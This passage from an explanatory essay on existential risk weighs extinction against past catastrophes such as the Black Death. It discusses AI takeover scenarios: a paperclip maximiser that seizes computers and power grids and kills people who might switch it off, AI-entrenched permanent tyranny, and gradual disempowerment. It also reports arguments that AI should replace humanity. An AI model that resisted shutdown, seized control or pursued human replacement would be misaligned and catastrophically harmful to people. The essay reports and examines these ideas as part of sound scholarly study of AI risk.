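- We might owe it to past generations to continue. He replies that they wanted humanity to live well, not to survive in misery.
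- People in a long happy future might evolve to like risk more. He answers that those who would suffer in the miserable future should have more say than those who were lucky.
- Buchak's theory might be wrong. A birdwatcher who plays safe on two trips could see 98 species in total when two gambles that offset each other would have guaranteed 100. He replies that if she knew about both trips in advance, she would plan them together and choose the gambles.

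One could also reject the whole method, on the ground that nobody may decide to end humanity on everyone else's behalf. Pettigrew expects this to leave a strict utilitarian unmoved, but most people aren't strict utilitarians. His list of options also omits work that a cautious donor could fund to make a miserable future less likely without making extinction more likely, such as protecting people from tyranny. If this work prevented misery as effectively as the Quiet End Foundation, it would be the better choice by Pettigrew's own method.

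### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Bostrom shows what follows if we multiply these populations by probabilities. With 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. He then supposes a 1% chance that the figure of 10⁵² is right, and a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point:

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

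Bostrom himself gives 10²⁰, which is ten billion times smaller. Even an error that large does not change his conclusion, and that is a good reason to be uneasy about the method.

Pettigrew compares two ways one donor could give the same sum. A gift to a malaria charity has a 90% chance of saving ten children, each of whom would live another 70 years, so it adds 630 years of life on average. A gift to a fund against extinction lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a million billion. With nine billion billion years of human life at stake, that adds 9,000 years on average, more than the first gift, although it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Many people think a theory is mistaken if it implies that the second gift is always better.

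The best defence of giving weight to tiny chances of saving enormous numbers of people is that it is just as hard to say when a probability becomes too small to matter. Suppose you can save one person for certain, and someone offers you a 90% chance of saving two instead. Each further trade doubles the number saved and cuts the probability by a tenth of its current value. Each trade looks reasonable, but after a hundred of them you have a 1 in 38,000 chance of saving about 10³⁰ people. Anyone who would rather save one person for certain than take that final gamble has to refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to explain why that trade is worse than the one before.

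This shows that ignoring small chances has drawbacks. But the defence depends on knowing the chances, and nobody can tell whether a particular gift lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ or raises it by the same amount. The defence works better for a large government programme. The one that Shulman and Thornley propose, for example, is meant to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, which is no smaller than many risks that safety regulators deal with. Using the estimate of 100 trillion future lives on Earth, a programme that cut the risk of extinction by that much would save 100 billion lives on average, so the argument doesn't depend on people filling the galaxy.

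One can also refuse to add up losses across different people. The philosopher Marina Moreno concludes that longtermism loses its support if we refuse, according to *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022). But refusing also makes it hard to explain why the Black Death was worse than a plague that killed a single village.

### Discounting the future

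Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. This makes sense for money, since people expect to be richer later and might not live to collect. A more controversial reason is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Even a low rate of pure time preference gives the distant future almost no weight. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now.

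Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among earlier defenders of that position. By contrast, someone in 1348 who discounted future deaths at 1% a year would have given one death in Florence that year more weight than 850 deaths in 2026. Few people alive now would accept that they count for so little because they were born later.

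Someone who wants to discount the future can avoid this objection by appealing to the chance that people won't be around to enjoy it. Thorstad points out that a high risk of extinction reduces the future's expected value without any preference for the present. A constant risk of one in six per century works like a discount rate of about 0.18% a year. That is lower than the rates economists normally use, but it still reduces the value of a billion years to that of about five centuries. If the risk falls over time, however, the discount rate has to fall too.

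### From ten times as bad to millions

Suppose that a new plague killed 10% of humanity, the share Fabiano gives for the Black Death, and that the survivors recovered without any lasting effect on later generations. It would kill 830 million people. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion and also prevent *E* centuries of future lives, at 8.3 billion a century. If a life prevented counts as much as a death, the ratio between the two losses is

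(8.3 billion + 8.3 billion × *E*) ÷ 830 million = 10 × (1 + *E*)

| Assumption about the future | *E* | Extinction compared with the plague |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives don't count, or their good and bad cancel out | 0 | 10 times as bad |
| Humanity lasts a billion years, discounted at 1% a year | 1 | 20 |
| Risk of one in six in every century | 5 | 60 |
| Risk of one in six for two centuries, then 0.1% | 695 | 7,000 |
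| Humanity lasts a million years | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Humanity lasts ten million years, as Sagan assumed | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Humanity lasts a billion years | 10 million | 100 million |

The number of deaths is the same in every row. If people filled the Milky Way, the ratio would be about 10²⁷. If later lives contained more misery than happiness, the ratio would fall below ten, and if the misery were great enough, extinction would not be a loss on balance.

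Like Parfit's ranking, the high ratios depend on humanity recovering from the lesser catastrophe. If the plague had a 1% chance of permanently destroying humanity's prospects, extinction would be at most about 100 times as bad as the plague, however many people might have lived in the future. A ratio of a million requires that chance to be below one in a million.

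## AI catastrophes that a death toll does not measure

A permanent global tyranny might take power without killing anyone, and it would still be an existential catastrophe. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom calls sudden extinction a "bang" and names three slower or less deadly failures. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, and in a "whimper" it gradually loses the things people value. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

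People who warn about AI often mention outcomes other than mass death alongside extinction. Benthall objects that the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which he attributes to the AI safety researcher Samuel Marks, does not define what would be similarly bad. Domination seems to be one such outcome. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Benthall points out that losing power is a different harm from dying, and suggests studying how successfully people have dominated one another in the past.

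### Losing control to AI

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "decisive" for the risk of an abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects beyond recovery. The standard example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers, factories and power grids to make more paperclips, and it kills people because they might switch it off. An AI that could make people powerless without killing them would have less reason to kill them, but they would still have no say over the future.

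In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. Past arms races also carried two of them, that a rival would win and that the race would start a war. The danger they consider new is that both countries could lose control to something far more intelligent than people.

Colonial conquest is the closest historical parallel to humans losing control to AI, since whole peoples lost control of their land and laws to better-armed outsiders. Most colonies in Africa and Asia became independent within thirty years of the Second World War, partly because their rulers needed local workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and because many voters in the ruling countries had turned against empire. An AI that could run its own power stations and factories would not need human workers, taxpayers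 or soldiers, and it would not answer to voters.

### A tyranny that nobody could remove

Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade (the real one lasted twelve years) would be extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Under his classification of risks, an equally cruel regime that ruled the whole world permanently would be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed no more people.

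Nazi Germany probably could not have lasted that long even if it had won the war. Hitler would have died, and his successors might have fought one another. The regime also depended on the loyalty of soldiers and officials, and some of its own officers tried to kill him in July 1944. The Soviet state lasted 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. No tyranny has governed the whole world, so each has had foreign rivals.

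East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people, and even more informers. That October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The security forces held back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. AI might make such a system less expensive and less dependent on human guards. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, though it does not originate authoritarian practices. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from people. They also think rapid growth could lead the major powers to set up a global government, which would have no rival states to defeat it.

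AI could therefore remove most of the things that have ended tyrannies. But the rulers would first have to make their AI systems reliably obey them, which nobody yet knows how to do. If they failed, they might lose power to the AI along with everyone else.

### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI trying to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for work about 60%. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't. People as a whole could lose their influence even if each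 AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than today, but machines make most decisions and direct most resources. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which could eventually lead to extinction. Obvious remedies may backfire. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

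Oil states are a partial parallel. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Kulveit and colleagues also mention Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, although their peoples have little power within modern states. Neither case goes as far as the future they fear, because every past economy and government still needed people. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the loss of an incentive that helped to create them.

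Kasirzadeh describes a more violent route that she calls accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. In her scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake news has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

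She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Greater connection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why it would be permanent. The economic disruption from COVID-19 was not, since world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

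Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both accounts each change makes the next one worse and hardly anyone resists. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to go through. People also act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. In the same way, fear of AI could cause upheaval long before AI was powerful enough to justify the fear. That upheaval might stop the changes from getting worse, or it might start a serious conflict.

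Jedlička is right that people rarely give up power quietly, but strikes and tax revolts worked because employers and kings needed the labour and money of the people who took part. If AI removes that need, resistance is much more likely to succeed early on, while people can still withhold something valuable.

### Greaves's search for a definition

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, looks for a definition that covers all these outcomes. She begins with the extinction of the human species, but humanity is bound to die out eventually, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. Even early extinction need not be one if humans evolved into, or were replaced by, another species whose lives went just as well. She therefore tries the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient (able to feel) life that originated on Earth, but this definition still leaves out a permanent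 tyranny.

Greaves next considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large part of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value relative to a future in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. Under this definition, even a trivial good deed could count as an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road changes who meets whom, which might lead unpredictably to a worldwide tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange, but not fatal to the definition.

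She prefers to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Her case of a dictatorship with a "narrow escape hatch" shows why. A tyranny takes over the world, but there is a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the tyranny is worth nothing. The takeover then reduces the expected value from 100 to

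0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

Bostrom and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's "potential". If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it remains 100 after the takeover, so the tyranny wouldn't count. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible, the definition leaves out the disasters people fear because humanity may not act wisely. Greaves concludes that potential should mean expected value.

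The definition also has to distinguish a catastrophe from the discovery that one has happened. In the case Greaves calls "secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but its victims don't know this. Suppose they think they have an 80% chance of overthrowing it, and that the future is worth 100 if they succeed and zero if they fail. They would put its expected value at 80, then at zero once they learned the truth. If any fall in expected value counted, learning the truth would be an existential catastrophe, although it changed nothing about the regime. Greaves avoids this by counting only losses that an event causes, which rules out the discovery because the takeover had already caused the loss.

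Greaves's last case is a sadist who creates a vast number of people this century and tortures them all. They outnumber the people expected to live after 2200, but they leave no descendants, and life then returns to normal. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, but it is temporary. Greaves thinks it reasonable to exclude such an unrealistic case by requiring the loss to be permanent. She ends by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, judged by the available evidence. A large fraction might be 50% or 90%.

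Greaves's definition gives Benthall a meaning for "similarly bad", but it doesn't settle which outcomes qualify. Suppose AI made people rich and comfortable but left them no influence. Someone who values only wellbeing might think little had been lost, while someone who values self-government might think nearly everything had. The definition also uses the badness of extinction as its benchmark. Greaves notes that people who don't think early extinction is enormously bad would need another one, though they may still regard a permanent tyranny as a disaster of the worst kind.

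### How the definition changes the comparison with the Black Death

The table applies three of these definitions to four events. In the last row, AI kills all humans, but the AI systems are conscious and go on to have excellent lives, as the evidence had suggested.

| Event | Human species dies out early | Most of the future's value is lost | Most of its expected value is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
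| Black Death | No | Possibly | No |
| Tyranny that lasts for ever | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tyranny that looks permanent but falls | No | No | Yes |
| AI kills everyone and flourishes | Yes | No | No |

The word "possibly" reflects the same problem as the road-crossing example. If Herlihy was right that the plague freed Europe from lasting poverty, and the industry that followed leads to an AI that destroys humanity's future, then the plague caused an existential catastrophe. Nobody in 1346 had reason to expect this, so the Black Death was not an existential catastrophe when judged by expected value.

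If a warning concerns only human extinction, readers can compare the predicted deaths with those of past catastrophes. Some warnings also cover the loss of most of the future's value, for example through permanent subjection to a regime or an AI. That might kill fewer people than the Black Death did, so the plague's death toll has no direct counterpart. Readers then have to compare the plague's effects on later centuries with those of permanent subjection.

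### Whether AI could be a future generation

The argument from lost generations rests on the assumption that nobody comes after humanity. This is a safe assumption about plague and war, since bacteria and bombs could not carry on a civilisation, but AI might be able to. Greaves accepts that an artificial species could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, provided it was intelligent and sentient. She adds that replacement by an AI without feelings might also avoid existential catastrophe, if the AI created large numbers of other beings who lived well.

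Some people would welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we can do so with little sacrifice. He concludes that if we could design artificial creatures with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the planet's resources. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces similar ideas to the computer scientists Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments in public debates about AI risk, found four speakers who said that AI could carry life from Earth to other planets. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that such ideas are gaining momentum, though some of their supporters explicitly oppose harming people.

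Shiller's argument for replacing humanity with AI is hard to dismiss for anyone who values the future by adding up happy lives. By Newberry's estimates, Earth could have 10,000 times as many future lives with digital minds as without them. If those minds were conscious and happy, the same reasoning that makes extinction by plague so terrible could make replacement by AI an improvement.

There are good reasons to resist that conclusion. Nobody knows whether a computer can feel anything, and a world of unfeeling machines would contain no wellbeing. An AI that took over by accident would also have no particular reason to create happy beings. The paperclip maximiser, for example, would fill the world with paperclips. If an AI did create conscious workers, it might treat them terribly, and the result could be worse than an empty planet.

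*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) expects AI to surpass people at almost everything but argues that it could never develop a meaningful ethics. Even if that were true, a being doesn't need an ethical theory for its happiness to matter. Johann Frick's view that humanity is worth conserving for its own sake is a more persuasive objection to replacing people with AI, as is the view that nobody may kill eight billion people to make room for someone better.

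In the previous section's comparison, extinction was about 100,000 times as bad as a plague that killed 10% of people, if humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years. Suppose there is some chance that AI successors would have a future as large and good as the one humanity lost.

| Chance of equally good successors | Extinction compared with the plague |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 times as bad |
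| 50% | 50,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 |
| Certain | 10 |

Even someone who is 99% sure that AI would be a worthy successor should therefore think human extinction far worse than the plague. Only someone almost completely certain could count the loss as just the deaths of people now alive, and the successors would need to have better lives, or be far more numerous, to outweigh those deaths.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views about extinction into three groups, only some of which depend on whether humanity has successors. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only because of how it happens, so successors make no difference because they would not undo the harm to the victims. On "further-loss views", such as Parfit's, the absence of later generations is an additional loss, so it matters a great deal whether AI could replace them. "Pro-extinctionist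 views" hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

### AI disasters that leave survivors

AI could also cause disasters much like those of the past. Someone might use it to design a virus that killed 3% of humanity, about 250 million people, after which the survivors rebuilt. The Second World War killed about the same share. A war that began because two countries were racing to build superintelligence could also be compared with past wars. Historians' evidence about death tolls and recovery is directly useful for disasters like these, and comparing them doesn't require deciding how much unborn people count.

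They also make up a good part of the danger. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 in the 2022 tournament, 2.1% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, leave about 1.7% for disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone. At today's population, and if each killed only the minimum of 10%, the expected deaths are

- disasters with survivors: 0.0172 × 830 million ≈ 14 million
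- extinction: 0.0038 × 8.3 billion ≈ 32 million

If the survivable disasters killed 22% of people on average, the two figures would be equal. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore worry about both.

Other large AI disasters might kill few people or none. Grey and Segerie set the threshold for a catastrophe at about a tenth of humanity affected. They include mass unemployment that destabilises economies, cyberattacks that cripple a country's banks, and surveillance that brings hundreds of millions of people under authoritarian control. The Great Depression of the 1930s is a better comparison for mass unemployment than the Black Death is. It put tens of millions of people out of work and helped to bring the Nazis to power, but a list of catastrophes ranked by deaths would leave it out.
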